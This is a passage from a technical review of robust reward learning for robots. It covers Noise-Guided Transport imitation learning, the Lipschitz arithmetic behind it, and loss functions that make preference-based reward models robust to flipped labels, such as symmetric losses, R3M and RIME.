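The function h(x) = x gives the same gap, with averages of 1 and 2, but its reward is 1 for standing still and 0.37 for running like the expert. An agent trained on this reward would stop moving. Its new transitions would then enter the buffer, and the next updates would raise the mismatch at a speed of 0. The distance alone does not determine a good reward, so the reward model needs a steady supply of new data from the agent.

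The equality also requires networks flexible enough to represent the best h; otherwise, the minimum of L understates the distance. One baseline estimates the same distance with a single ordinary network but performed worse. Blondé and colleagues conclude from this that optimising the distance does not fully explain performance.

### The arithmetic of the Lipschitz constants

The transport interpretation requires h to have a Lipschitz constant, Λ(h), of 1. By the composition rule, Λ(h) is at most Λ(ℓ) · (Λ(f) + Λ(f†)). The constants of f and f† add because, in the worst case, the outputs of the two networks move in opposite directions.

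Blondé and colleagues write the rule as an equality but prove only an upper bound. For example, if f matched f† everywhere, h would be constant under the Huber loss.

Spectral normalisation keeps the largest singular value of every weight matrix in f at 1. The frozen network starts with orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1. The activation function, a leaky ReLU, never stretches distances, so each network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 before any rescaling of its outputs. The sum in the rule is therefore 2 rather than 1, even when the loss has a constant of 1.

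The Huber loss has a constant of 1 only for a single output. Summed over 32 outputs, its gradient can have 32 entries of size 1, and therefore a length of √32, or about 5.7. The rule then limits Λ(h) to 11.3. If the program averages over the outputs instead, the limit is 0.35. Multiplying the outputs of both networks by 5 would raise either limit fivefold.

The transport reading still holds with a constant of 11.3, which only multiplies the largest gap by 11.3. Blondé and colleagues report that keeping the constant near 1, without spikes, is enough in practice. But the scale matters for the reward, since h appears in an exponent. For two inputs a distance of 1 apart, the rewards can differ by a factor of 1.4 if Λ(h) is 0.35, 2.7 if it is 1, and about 80,000 if it is 11.3.

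The exponential also limits the slope of the reward, whichever loss measures the mismatch. For a single output, the slope of exp(−½e²) with respect to the mismatch e never exceeds 0.61, and the maximum is the same with the Huber loss at δ = 1. The Huber loss is therefore needed to limit the slope of h, on which the training of f depends, but not the slope of the raw reward. Before training the agent, however, the program divides the rewards in each batch by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, which can undo the limit on the reward's slope. If these percentiles are 0.50 and 0.51, the division multiplies every slope by 100.

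### How much fifty transitions can guarantee

Blondé and colleagues also bound the error in L that comes from using a finite sample. Let D be the largest distance between any two inputs and n the number of independent transitions from each source. Replacing one transition changes the estimate of L by at most Λ(h)·D/n, and a standard inequality by McDiarmid turns this into

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−ε²n / (Λ(h)²D²)).

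The published version omits the factor of 2 needed to cover errors in both directions. With 50 transitions from each source, the error has at least a 95% probability of staying below 27% of Λ(h)·D, the largest value L can take. With 550 transitions, the bound is 8%.

The bound holds for a function h chosen before the data are seen, but training fits h to the sampled transitions. Suppose the agent behaves exactly like the expert, so the true distance is zero. The distance to the nearest of the 50 expert transitions is a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. It is zero on the demonstrations and positive on almost every new transition, so a flexible reward model could still penalise a perfect imitator. With hundreds of inputs, as in Humanoid, the nearest expert transition is usually far away. The transitions also come from the same few episodes, so they are not fully independent.

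### Results with one, four and eleven demonstrations

The main experiments cover Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Humanoid and Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target. The experts are SAC agents trained on the true reward. Each demonstration has 1,000 steps, and the learner receives every twentieth one, which gives it 50 transitions. Blondé and colleagues gave each method 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations and ran every setting with four random seeds, for 720 runs.

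The baselines fall into several groups:

- behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning;
- PWIL, which computes a transport-based reward without learning one;
- DAC and SAM, two closely related successors of GAIL that reuse old experience, in several variants;
- a version of random expert distillation;
- DiffAIL, whose classifier relies on a diffusion model.

In the first version of *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2025) state that the methods they compare share all their code except the reward mechanism. This makes the comparison much fairer than one between published scores.

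Noise-Guided Transport reached expert level on all the tasks, and no baseline did as well overall. DiffAIL did well on Humanoid but poorly on most of the other tasks. Behavioural cloning did very well on Humanoid when trained on all 11,000 transitions from 11 demonstrations, so a learned reward is mainly useful when data are scarce. Noise-Guided Transport learned to make Humanoid walk from as few as 20 transitions, even without the expert's actions. It also did well on three Control Suite tasks with more varied starting positions.

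These results required different losses. The Huber loss and a variant that passes both sets of outputs through a softmax and compares them by squared error worked on every task except Humanoid. The variant did slightly better on some tasks. For Humanoid, Blondé and colleagues switched to the histogram loss. They say that they tuned no method for individual tasks, but choosing another loss after the default had failed on Humanoid comes close to tuning for that task.

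| Loss on the mismatch | Other tasks | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Huber, δ = 1 | expert level | unsatisfactory |
| Squared error after softmax | similar to Huber | no meaningful learning |
| Histogram | expert level, with different settings | expert level |
| Plain squared error | no result reported | no result reported |

A further 92 runs tested other design choices. Removing spectral normalisation made training collapse completely. Replacing the orthogonal initialisation of the output layers with a common alternative made training unstable and lowered returns. Reducing the number of outputs from 32 to 8 hurt performance substantially, while 16 and 64 worked about as well as 32.

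Spectral normalisation takes less computation than the gradient penalty that DAC and SAM need, which roughly doubles the computation needed for the reward model's gradients. But the measured difference in overall speed is small. On Humanoid, Noise-Guided Transport ran at 712 steps per second and DAC/SAM at 741. On Walker2d, they ran at 967 and 953.

### What the Huber loss contributed

The table is missing its last row, a comparison with a plain squared loss. A squared mismatch could plausibly grow out of control, but spectral normalisation, Adam and perhaps the tanh outputs also restrain it. A plain squared loss might therefore have done just as well on Ant or HalfCheetah.

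The failures on Humanoid show that a bounded gradient is not enough. The squared error after a softmax produced no meaningful learning, while the histogram loss succeeded, yet the gradients of both have the same bound of √2. For the squared error, the gradient with respect to the outputs of f is twice the difference between the two sets of probabilities, multiplied by the derivative of the softmax. The difference has a length of at most √2 and the derivative shrinks it by at least half, so the gradient's length is also at most √2. The softmax version may have stalled because its gradient vanishes when f puts nearly all its probability on one output, much as Tukey's gradient vanishes for large residuals.

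Blondé and colleagues also chose the histogram loss because it spreads each target over neighbouring bins, which reduces overfitting, and because it uses the order of the bins. They cite evidence that classification losses produce better internal representations and cope better with changing targets. The switch changes the reward model in other ways. With 21 bins for each of the 32 outputs, f has 672 outputs instead of 32. The default spread σ is 0.25 for expert data but 0.05 for agent data, so L subtracts the averages of two different functions and no longer corresponds exactly to a transport distance. The Humanoid result doesn't show how much each of these changes contributed.

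The experiments also contain nothing like a corrupted reward, because the demonstrations are clean recordings of trained agents from the same simulator. The closest equivalent would be a faulty demonstration, such as one with a stumble. The Huber loss would keep a single bad transition with a large mismatch from dominating the batch, but it would still train f to match f† on that transition, so the agent would earn a high reward for stumbling. A direct test could replace a tenth of the expert transitions with random behaviour and compare the Huber and squared losses on otherwise identical agents.

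### Rewards that change smoothly with their input

The collapse without spectral normalisation fits an earlier finding. In the 2020 study, Blondé and colleagues examined SAM, which trains a classifier D to output a probability between 0 and 1 that a transition comes from the expert. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D). The study adds a gradient penalty to the classifier's loss,

10 · (‖∇D‖ − 1)²,

where ∇D is the derivative of D with respect to the state and action. The program computes the penalty at random points on the lines between expert and agent transitions. It pushes the slope of D towards 1 there, which encourages a Lipschitz constant near 1 in that region but guarantees nothing elsewhere.

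Each agent received up to ten demonstrations of about 50 transitions, and each experiment used five seeds with 16 parallel workers. Without the gradient penalty, agents earned almost no reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more but still left the agents far below the expert. With the penalty, they came close to expert level. The gap was large on every task except the easiest, balancing a double pendulum.

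Blondé and colleagues propose that the classifier overfits, giving high scores only in narrow peaks around the demonstrations. SAM trains its Q-function on old experience, with the Q-function's own estimates of later values in the targets. In their account, this carries the peaks over into the Q-function, and training then pushes the policy toward them. The original GAIL learns from the agent's latest behaviour and averages rewards over longer stretches, which dilutes a single peak. The penalty was not necessary in that setting. Agents learned faster without it on Ant and HalfCheetah, but did best with it on Humanoid.

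Using the penalty to smooth the classifier along the lines between the agent's and the expert's transitions generally gave higher and steadier returns than using it to smooth in all directions around either set. This is probably because the reward then rises gradually towards the expert along those lines.

The form of the reward also matters, because limiting the slope of D does not automatically limit the slope of the reward. Where D has a slope of 1, the reward −log(1 − D) has a slope of 1/(1 − D), and the alternative, log D, has a slope of 1/D. Early in training, D is close to 0 on the agent's behaviour, and at D = 0.01 these slopes are about 1 and 100, respectively. The log D reward performed poorly in their tests, and they suggest this difference in slope as the cause.

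They also try to prove that a smooth reward leads to a smooth Q-function. When the reward has Lipschitz constant K, small differences in state never grow, and the policy ignores the state, their formula gives the Q-function a Lipschitz constant of at most 7.1K at a discount factor γ of 0.99. But if the state never changes and the reward is K times the state, the true constant is 100K. The proof replaces the square of a sum with a sum of squares, which fails when the terms have the same sign. A corrected bound is K/(1 − γg), where g is the largest factor by which a small difference in state and action can grow in one step under the policy. Over an infinite horizon, this bound exists only if γg is below 1. For a walking robot, g may well be too large, because a slightly different foot placement can lead to a fall.

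The title of the 2020 paper is too strong. A later study of more than 500,000 trained agents found that ordinary regularisers such as dropout and weight decay often did as well as explicit limits on the slope. Blondé and colleagues reply that these regularisers also smooth the classifier indirectly, and that the explicit limits were always among the top performers. It is also unclear why spectral normalisation was too weak for SAM but sufficient for Noise-Guided Transport. Blondé and colleagues suggest that the mismatch leads to smoother learning than a classifier's output does, but the two methods also use different algorithms to train the agent.

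SAM shows that a Lipschitz loss does not make a reward Lipschitz in its input. It trains its classifier with cross-entropy. With labels of 0 and 1, the gradient of this loss with respect to the classifier's final score, before conversion to a probability, never exceeds 1 in size. The loss was therefore already Lipschitz in the runs that failed, but nothing limited how far the score could change between neighbouring states.

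A smooth reward model can still be badly wrong because of an outlier. Limiting the slope prevents the model from fitting a corrupted reward as an isolated peak, but under the squared loss the outlier still shifts the predictions for all the neighbouring states, much as it shifted the mean of the ten rewards at one state. Smoothness can also guard against errors in the inputs rather than the rewards. *On the Benefits of Inducing Local Lipschitzness* (2021) studies how the local smoothness of GAIL's classifier and policy affects robustness to corrupted observations.

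## Preference labels: theory and experiments with simulated errors

The usual loss for preference labels already has a bounded gradient, but reward models trained with it can still be very inaccurate when some labels are flipped. Once the model has learned the correct labels, their gradients shrink to nearly zero, while a flipped label's gradient stays near its maximum. Most remedies either use a loss whose gradient shrinks when the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label, or remove or reverse suspicious labels.

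### The Bradley–Terry loss

A preference label names the better of two segments. Let D be the model's total reward for the segment that the label names as better, minus its total for the other segment. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the label the probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)),

and training minimises −log P, the logistic loss. The derivative of this loss with respect to D is −(1 − P), so its size never exceeds 1, without any threshold to set.

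Suppose the model rates the better segment 5 points higher. If the label is correct, D = 5 and the gradient is 0.007. If the label is flipped, D = −5 and the gradient is 0.993, as large as the combined gradients of e⁵, or about 148, correct labels on equally clear pairs. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) derive this ratio in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* and use it to explain why mislabelled pairs do so much damage. The ratio grows without limit as the rating gap widens, because the correct labels' gradients shrink towards zero while the flipped label's gradient stays below 1.

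If 10% of the labels on a group of similar pairs are flipped, there are nine correct labels for each flipped one, and training settles at a reward difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. This happens whether the better segment is slightly better or far better, so training recovers the ranking but not the size of the true reward difference. With only a few hundred labels, a flipped pair may not have nine similar neighbours, and a flexible network can then fit the flipped label and rank the two segments wrongly.

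### Wrong labels in B-Pref

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of simulated teachers that compare segments by their true rewards but have specific flaws. One teacher flips each label with 10% probability. Another draws labels from the Bradley–Terry probability, so its mistakes fall mainly on close pairs. The others give more weight to the end of a segment, skip pairs where neither segment earns much reward, or call similar segments equal.

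The benchmark covers Walker and Quadruped from the Control Suite and two Meta-World tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on it, with ten runs per setting. PrefPPO trains the agent with PPO. PEBBLE trains it with SAC, first explores without labels, and recalculates the rewards of old experience whenever the reward model changes. Both did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often poorly with the teacher that flips 10% of them and the one that draws labels at random.

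Their reward model passes each predicted reward through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. This gives little protection against flipped labels because Control Suite segments have 50 steps, so D can still reach 100.

Later experiments found less damage at this error rate. In *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), flipping 10% of the labels reduced PEBBLE's average return on Walker from 877 to 749 and its success rate on a button-pressing task from 100% to 93%. With 30% flipped, the return was 431 and the success rate 22%, even though the agent received twice as many labels.

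### Losses that let the majority decide

The probability MAE is the absolute difference between a label and its predicted probability, or 1 − P. Its gradient with respect to D has magnitude P(1 − P), which is 0.007 at both D = 5 and D = −5. A flipped label and a correct one on equally clear pairs therefore have equally large effects on the update, and the more numerous labels determine its direction.

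Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, give a general condition for robustness to label noise. A loss is symmetric if its values over all possible labels sum to the same constant whatever the model predicts. For preferences, this means L(D) + L(−D) = C. The probability MAE satisfies the condition with C = 1. The logistic loss does not, because its sum is 1.39 at D = 0 and 5.01 at D = 5.

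If each label is flipped with probability η, the expected loss for a pair is

(1 − η)L(D) + ηL(−D) = (1 − η)L(D) + η(C − L(D)) = ηC + (1 − 2η)L(D).

The average noisy loss equals the average clean loss multiplied by 1 − 2η, plus a constant. If fewer than half the labels are flipped (η < 1/2), the same reward model therefore minimises both. This result is about averages over unlimited data, so a network can still memorise the flipped labels in a small data set.

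People make more mistakes on close pairs, so the error rate η is rarely the same for every pair. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the result still holds when η varies, as long as it stays below one half and some model has zero loss on the clean labels. If the lowest clean loss is ρ, training on noisy labels gives a clean loss of at most ρ/(1 − 2η_max), where η_max is the highest error rate. With ρ = 0.05 and an error rate of up to 40%, this bound is 0.25, five times the lowest clean loss.

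A person may also tend to click on the left-hand video. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this bias is harmless for symmetric losses. Swapping the two segments reverses the label, so errors that depend on position are equivalent to uniform errors at the average rate. If the better segment is on the right in half the pairs, and the person mislabels 40% of those and none of the others, the equivalent rate is 20%. The proof does not cover errors that depend on the segments themselves, such as always preferring the faster gait.

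A convex loss can satisfy the symmetry condition only if it is a straight line. If L(D) is convex, then C − L(−D) is concave, and the symmetry condition makes the two equal, so L is both convex and concave. The straight-line loss 1 − D is called the unhinged loss. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) generalises this uniqueness result to any number of classes and constructs a family of losses between the unhinged loss and the probability MAE.

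Under the unhinged loss, every label, flipped or correct, contributes a gradient of magnitude 1, however strongly the model contradicts it. The effect of flipped labels depends more on the balance between their gradients and those of correct labels than on the size of either.

Nishimori and colleagues tested several losses by training reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. They used five random seeds. The table shows how often the models ranked new pairs correctly. The sigmoid loss is the same as the probability MAE, and the ramp loss is a straight line cut off at 0 and 1.

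| Loss | Symmetric? | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | no | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | no | 89.4% | 81.2% | 74.5% | 66.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | yes | 77.7% | 76.9% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | yes | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% | 82.2% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | yes | 91.2% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |

The sigmoid loss did slightly better than the logistic loss even without added flips. One likely reason is that the labels were drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula and so already contained errors. For example, if the digit itself is the reward, a 3 beats a 4 in 27% of comparisons. Symmetry alone is not enough, since the unhinged loss is symmetric but had by far the lowest accuracy on the original labels.

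### What symmetric losses give up

During training, a flipped label cannot be distinguished from a correct one that the model has not yet learned. If the model wrongly scores a robot's first successful grasp 5 points below a failure, a correct label on that pair has a gradient of 0.993 under the logistic loss but only 0.007 under the probability MAE. With the MAE, the model may therefore take very long to correct the mistake. Redescending losses have the same weakness with rare large rewards.

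This drawback can be severe in classification with many classes. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With clean labels, cross-entropy reached an accuracy of 66.6% and a loss equivalent to the probability MAE reached 12.1%. An untrained model gives the correct class a probability P of about 0.01, so the MAE gradient, P(1 − P), is also about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy. Preferences are easier because an untrained reward model starts near P = 0.5, where the gradient is 0.25 for MAE and 0.5 for cross-entropy. Adam largely cancels a uniform factor of two, so the main drawback for reward models comes later in training, from correct labels to which the model gives a very low probability.

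Symmetric losses also fail to recover the sizes of rewards. If people prefer one segment to another in 60% of comparisons, the expected probability MAE falls steadily as the reward difference grows, so training keeps increasing the difference, just as it would if they preferred that segment in 99% of comparisons. The logistic loss is instead minimized at a difference of 0.4 for the 60% preference and 4.6 for the 99% preference.

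Nishimori and colleagues prove that ranking rewards correctly is enough to improve on an existing policy, but their proof covers only single decisions. A robot's return is the sum of its rewards over many steps, so the sizes of the rewards matter too. Suppose a model scores segments with true returns of 0, 4 and 10 as 0, 2 and 3.2. It ranks all three correctly, but it gives two segments worth 4 each a higher total (4) than one worth 10 followed by one worth 0 (3.2).

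### Capping the logistic gradient

Another way to reduce the influence of flipped labels is to cap the logistic gradient at some τ below 1, which makes the loss linear wherever 1 − P exceeds τ. Menon and colleagues call this a Huberised loss and show that such per-sample clipping does not protect a classifier from flipped labels. They prove that for every such loss there is a data set that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, but on which training with uniformly flipped labels does no better than guessing.

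The repair is to cap a different derivative. The logistic loss is −log P, whose derivative with respect to the probability P is −1/P. Menon and colleagues cap this derivative at τ, now a number above 1, and leave the conversion from D to P unchanged. The resulting partially Huberised loss is

- −log P if P > 1/τ
- −τP + log τ + 1 if P ≤ 1/τ.

In the second case, the gradient with respect to D is τP(1 − P), which approaches zero as the model becomes more certain that the label is wrong. The table compares gradients with respect to D for the losses discussed so far.

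| Reward difference D | Logistic | Capped at 0.5 | Partially Huberised, τ = 2 | Probability MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Correct labels needed to balance one flipped label at a difference of 5 | 148 | 75 | 2 | 1 |

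The last row shows why the theorem holds. Capping the gradient halves the number of correct labels needed, but that number still grows exponentially with the reward difference. Under the partially Huberised loss, the number never exceeds τ. Menon and colleagues prove that label noise can then raise the clean solution's loss only a limited amount above the minimum. This guarantee is weaker than the one for symmetric losses, but the partially Huberised loss has as large a gradient at the start of training as the logistic loss.

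Menon and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels corrupted, accuracy was 61.4% with cross-entropy, 56.7% with cross-entropy and batch gradient clipping, and 83.6% with the partially Huberised loss. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, the partially Huberised loss reached 66.2%, so it avoided the slow learning of the probability MAE. They caution that their counterexample is a worst case and that the harm may be much smaller with real data and nonlinear networks. Researchers do not appear to have tried the partially Huberised loss on reward models for robots.

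### R3M: a correction for every label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R3M that gives every label i its own correction δᵢ. The label's probability becomes 1/(1 + e^(−D − δᵢ)), and the loss is

−log(1 / (1 + e^(−D − δᵢ))) + λ|δᵢ|.

The penalty weight λ is between 0 and 1 and keeps most corrections at zero. For a fixed reward model, the best correction follows in three steps.

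1. Raising δᵢ slightly from zero lowers the first term at a rate of 1 − P and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. If 1 − P is at most λ, the best correction is zero and the loss is the ordinary logistic loss.
2. Otherwise δᵢ rises until the first term's gradient has fallen to λ. This happens when D + δᵢ = ln(1/λ − 1), so δᵢ = ln(1/λ − 1) − D.
3. Putting this value back into the loss gives λ(ln(1/λ − 1) − D) − ln(1 − λ), a straight line in D with slope −λ.

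The gradient with respect to D is therefore the smaller of 1 − P and λ, so R3M is the logistic loss with its gradient capped at λ. The Huber loss arises in the same way, from a squared loss with a penalised correction for each observation. With λ = 0.1, a flipped label at D = −5 receives a correction of 7.2, and about 15 correct labels can balance it, compared with 148 without the cap. But before training, every label receives a correction of 2.2, so correct labels also start with a gradient of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

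Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true rewards, although Menon and colleagues proved that the same capped loss is not robust. The two theorems make different assumptions. The R3M theorem covers single decisions with finitely many states and actions, where each state–action pair has its own reward, and it bounds the size of all rewards and corruptions. The squared error in the rewards is then at most proportional to

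(s + number of state–action pairs) / n,

where s is the number of corrupted labels and n the number of labels. The error goes to zero only if corrupted labels become an ever smaller share of the data. The counterexample has a fixed share of flipped labels and a linear model whose inputs make the flips as harmful as possible. At a steady 10% of corrupted labels, the R3M bound never falls to zero either.

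The theorem also gives no reason to prefer R3M to the ordinary logistic loss. It sets the penalty to 1/n in a loss averaged over n labels, which corresponds to λ = 1 for each label. Since 1 − P is always below 1, every correction is then zero and R3M becomes the logistic loss. The experiments use λ from 0.1 to 0.9, which the theorem does not cover.

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M with PPO on the PyBullet versions of HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, with ten seeds and three kinds of simulated error:

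- stochastic errors, with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry probability at three temperatures;
- myopic errors, from a teacher who gives more weight to the end of each segment;
- irrational errors, which flip the pairs with the largest true difference in each batch, up to 25% of the labels.

The table averages scores over the three levels of each kind of noise. A score of 1 equals the return of an agent trained on the true reward.

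| Errors | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, R3M | Ant, logistic | Ant, R3M | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Myopic | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Irrational | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

R3M had the higher return in 26 of the 27 settings. Oddly, its average gain was only 0.05 for irrational errors, where labels contradict confident predictions and a cap should reduce their influence, but 0.13 for stochastic errors, which contain no outliers. Stochastic errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula apart from a scale factor, so the logistic loss is already the right one for them.

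Tuning may account for part of the gains. Bukharin and colleagues chose the settings with the highest return, and they tried nine times as many for R3M as for the logistic loss because they also tuned λ over nine values. The standard deviations are often between 0.1 and 0.3, so the larger search can produce a noticeable advantage by chance. However, they report that values of λ near the selected ones also beat the logistic loss.

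### RIME: filtering and relabelling

Cheng and colleagues leave the logistic loss unchanged and select which labels to use. Their method, RIME, builds on PEBBLE and relies on the fact that networks tend to learn correct labels first. If the model's loss is at most ρ on every correct label, it gives the true preference a probability of at least e^(−ρ). A flipped label on the same pair then has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ) and a loss of at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2. With ρ = 0.1, correct labels have losses up to 0.1 and flipped labels have losses above 2.35. At ρ = 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both options equal probability, the two ranges meet and a loss threshold can no longer separate the labels.

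RIME estimates ρ from the labels it trusted at the previous update. It adds a margin based on the spread of the losses, which is wide at first and narrows during training, because new behaviour can make correct labels look surprising. The program then handles each label according to its loss:

- below the threshold, it uses the label as it is;
- above 6.9, where the model gives the label a probability below 0.001, it reverses the label;
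- in between, it ignores the label.

Ignoring a label sets its gradient to zero. Reversing it adds a gradient of less than 0.001, but if the model's preference later starts to shift, the reversed label's gradient will oppose that shift.

These rules depend on the model being roughly right, since a confidently wrong model would reverse correct labels. To give the reward model a better start than random weights, RIME uses squared loss to train it during PEBBLE's initial exploration to predict the exploration bonus, which is higher in unfamiliar states. The reward model is then consistent with the agent's policy when the labelled phase begins.

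RIME beat PEBBLE on five of six tasks, averaged over five error rates from 10% to 30% with ten runs each. On Quadruped, RIME's average return was 416, compared with 209 for PEBBLE, and its success rate at pressing the button was 86%, compared with 50%. The two were about level on Cheetah, at 602 and 605. Three algorithms designed to need fewer labels did worse than PEBBLE on every task, probably because they depend more on each label.

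Cheng and colleagues also added other robust methods to PEBBLE and tested them with 30% of the labels flipped, which is the most direct comparison of preference losses on simulated robots. The t-CE loss is the sum (1 − P) + (1 − P)²/2 + (1 − P)³/3 + (1 − P)⁴/4. Its first term is the probability MAE, and the infinite series equals the logistic loss. The gradient of t-CE at D = −5 is 0.026.

| Method | Walker, return | Quadruped, return | Button Press, success | Hammer, success |
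|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE (logistic loss) | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Probability MAE | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| t-CE | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| Dropping the largest losses | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Changing only the loss to the probability MAE roughly doubled the return on Quadruped and tripled the success rate on the button-pressing task. It made almost no difference on Walker, where the standard deviation was 295. Results on Hammer also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 42 points for RIME.

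Cheng and colleagues conclude that selecting labels works better than changing the loss, but only RIME had the improved starting point, which makes the comparison less clear. In an ablation without it, RIME's filtering and relabelling scored 457 on Walker and 65% on Button Press, against 453 and 71% for the probability MAE. Dropping the largest losses did better than either, but this method dropped up to 30% of the labels, exactly the share that was wrong, which an engineer wouldn't usually know. A fairer test would give every method the same starting point.

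Adding labels helped as much as using a better method. With 30% of the labels flipped, doubling their number from 500 to 1,000 raised RIME's return on Walker from 493 to 741, and doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 raised RIME's success rate on the button-pressing task from 39% to 80%. The main experiments used these larger numbers of labels at error rates of 20% and above, so the results at 10% and 30% are not directly comparable.

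### Label smoothing

Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, replacing the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. This improved PEBBLE only marginally on Walker with 10% of labels flipped, and the table above shows no consistent benefit from the same smoothing values at 30%.

This is because smoothing mainly affects correct labels, and reduces the size of the gradient from a flipped label at D = −5 only from 0.993 to 0.943. With smoothing, correct labels increase the reward difference only up to ln 19, or about 2.9, and reduce it above that. On average, smoothing by this amount has the same effect as flipping another 5% of the labels at random. With 10% already flipped, the reward difference settles at 1.8 instead of 2.2.

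*Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (2020) notes the same equivalence between smoothing and added noise, but also relates smoothing to methods that correct the loss for known error rates, and finds that it can compete with them. Smoothing keeps a network from becoming overconfident, which may help a classifier when only the most probable class matters. For a reward model, the size of the difference in reward also matters, and smoothing compresses it further.

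### Changing the reward model

Some newer methods change what the reward model predicts. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) transfers preference labels from one robot task to another, which produces some wrong labels. Its reward model predicts a mean and a variance for each reward, so that it can represent uncertainty about pairs with unreliable labels.

Rajaram and colleagues drop the Bradley–Terry loss in a method called SARA. It puts all preferred segments into one set and all rejected segments into another, discarding the pairings. A network learns summaries that distinguish the two sets. The reward for new behaviour is its cosine similarity to the preferred set's summary, a number between −1 and 1. A flipped label adds one misplaced segment to each set instead of reversing a comparison.

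The experiments with SARA used fixed data sets for Hopper, Walker2d and a robot arm in a kitchen, with 100 to 500 labelled pairs each. Up to 40% of the labels were flipped, and the agents were trained with IQL. The main baseline, Preference Transformer, is a Bradley–Terry reward model. The table averages the scores over six data sets, with eight seeds each.

| Reward model | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
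|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| Preference Transformer, dropping the largest losses | 75.4 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 64.4 |
| SARA | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 |

SARA's average hardly changed at error rates up to 20%. The Bradley–Terry model's average did not fall at 10% but fell by about ten points at 20%. Dropping the largest losses recovered less than half of that difference. Rajaram and colleagues did not test the probability MAE or any other robust preference loss.

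Agents' scores on these data sets also depend fairly little on the quality of the reward. Agents trained on the true reward averaged 76.2, slightly below SARA. On one Walker2d data set with 20% of the labels flipped, the Bradley–Terry model's rewards had a correlation of 0.11 with the true rewards, yet its agents scored 109, compared with 108 for agents trained on the true reward.

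## Feedback from vision-language models and people

In most of the experiments so far, researchers added wrong labels on purpose, but labels from real teachers already contain mistakes. Many recent teachers are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Two studies have compared cross-entropy with the probability MAE on labels from such models. The MAE clearly helped when Gemini rated single images, helped slightly when Gemini compared pairs, and made no visible difference when a smaller model compared pairs.

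### Ratings from Gemini

*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human rater with Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro. Its method, ERL-VLM, gives Gemini the task description and one or more images of the robot's behaviour, then asks for an analysis followed by a rating such as bad, average or good. ERL-VLM trains a reward model on these ratings and trains the agent on the rewards the model predicts.

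The program first rescales the predicted returns in each training batch so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then sets boundaries b₀ = 0, b₁, …, bₙ = 1 between the n ratings, so that the number of segments in each class matches the number of times Gemini gave that rating. A segment with rescaled return R receives rating i with probability

P(i) = exp(−(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−(R − bⱼ)(R − bⱼ₊₁)).

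The exponent is positive only for the class whose boundaries contain R, which makes that class the most probable. The loss adds up the absolute differences between the class probabilities and the observed rating. This gives 2(1 − P), twice the probability MAE, where P is the probability assigned to the observed rating.

Early in training, most ratings are "bad". A random batch may then contain only one class, so the boundaries between classes can't be placed sensibly, and the reward model learns to predict the most common rating everywhere. Luu and colleagues therefore include every class in each batch and give rarer ratings more weight.

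The experiments covered three Meta-World tasks (sweeping a puck into a hole, opening a drawer and kicking a ball into a goal), 20 household tasks with discrete actions, and three tasks on a real Sawyer arm. In simulation, the method outperformed the baselines on six of seven tasks or groups of tasks. On the real arm, it opened the drawer in 60% of trials, compared with 37% for an agent that received a reward only at the end of each demonstration and 23% for behavioural cloning. These results are for the whole method, and only an ablation on the Meta-World tasks isolates the effect of the loss.

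### Separating the loss from the balancing

The ablation covers all four combinations of loss and sampling.

| Version | Loss | Balanced batches |
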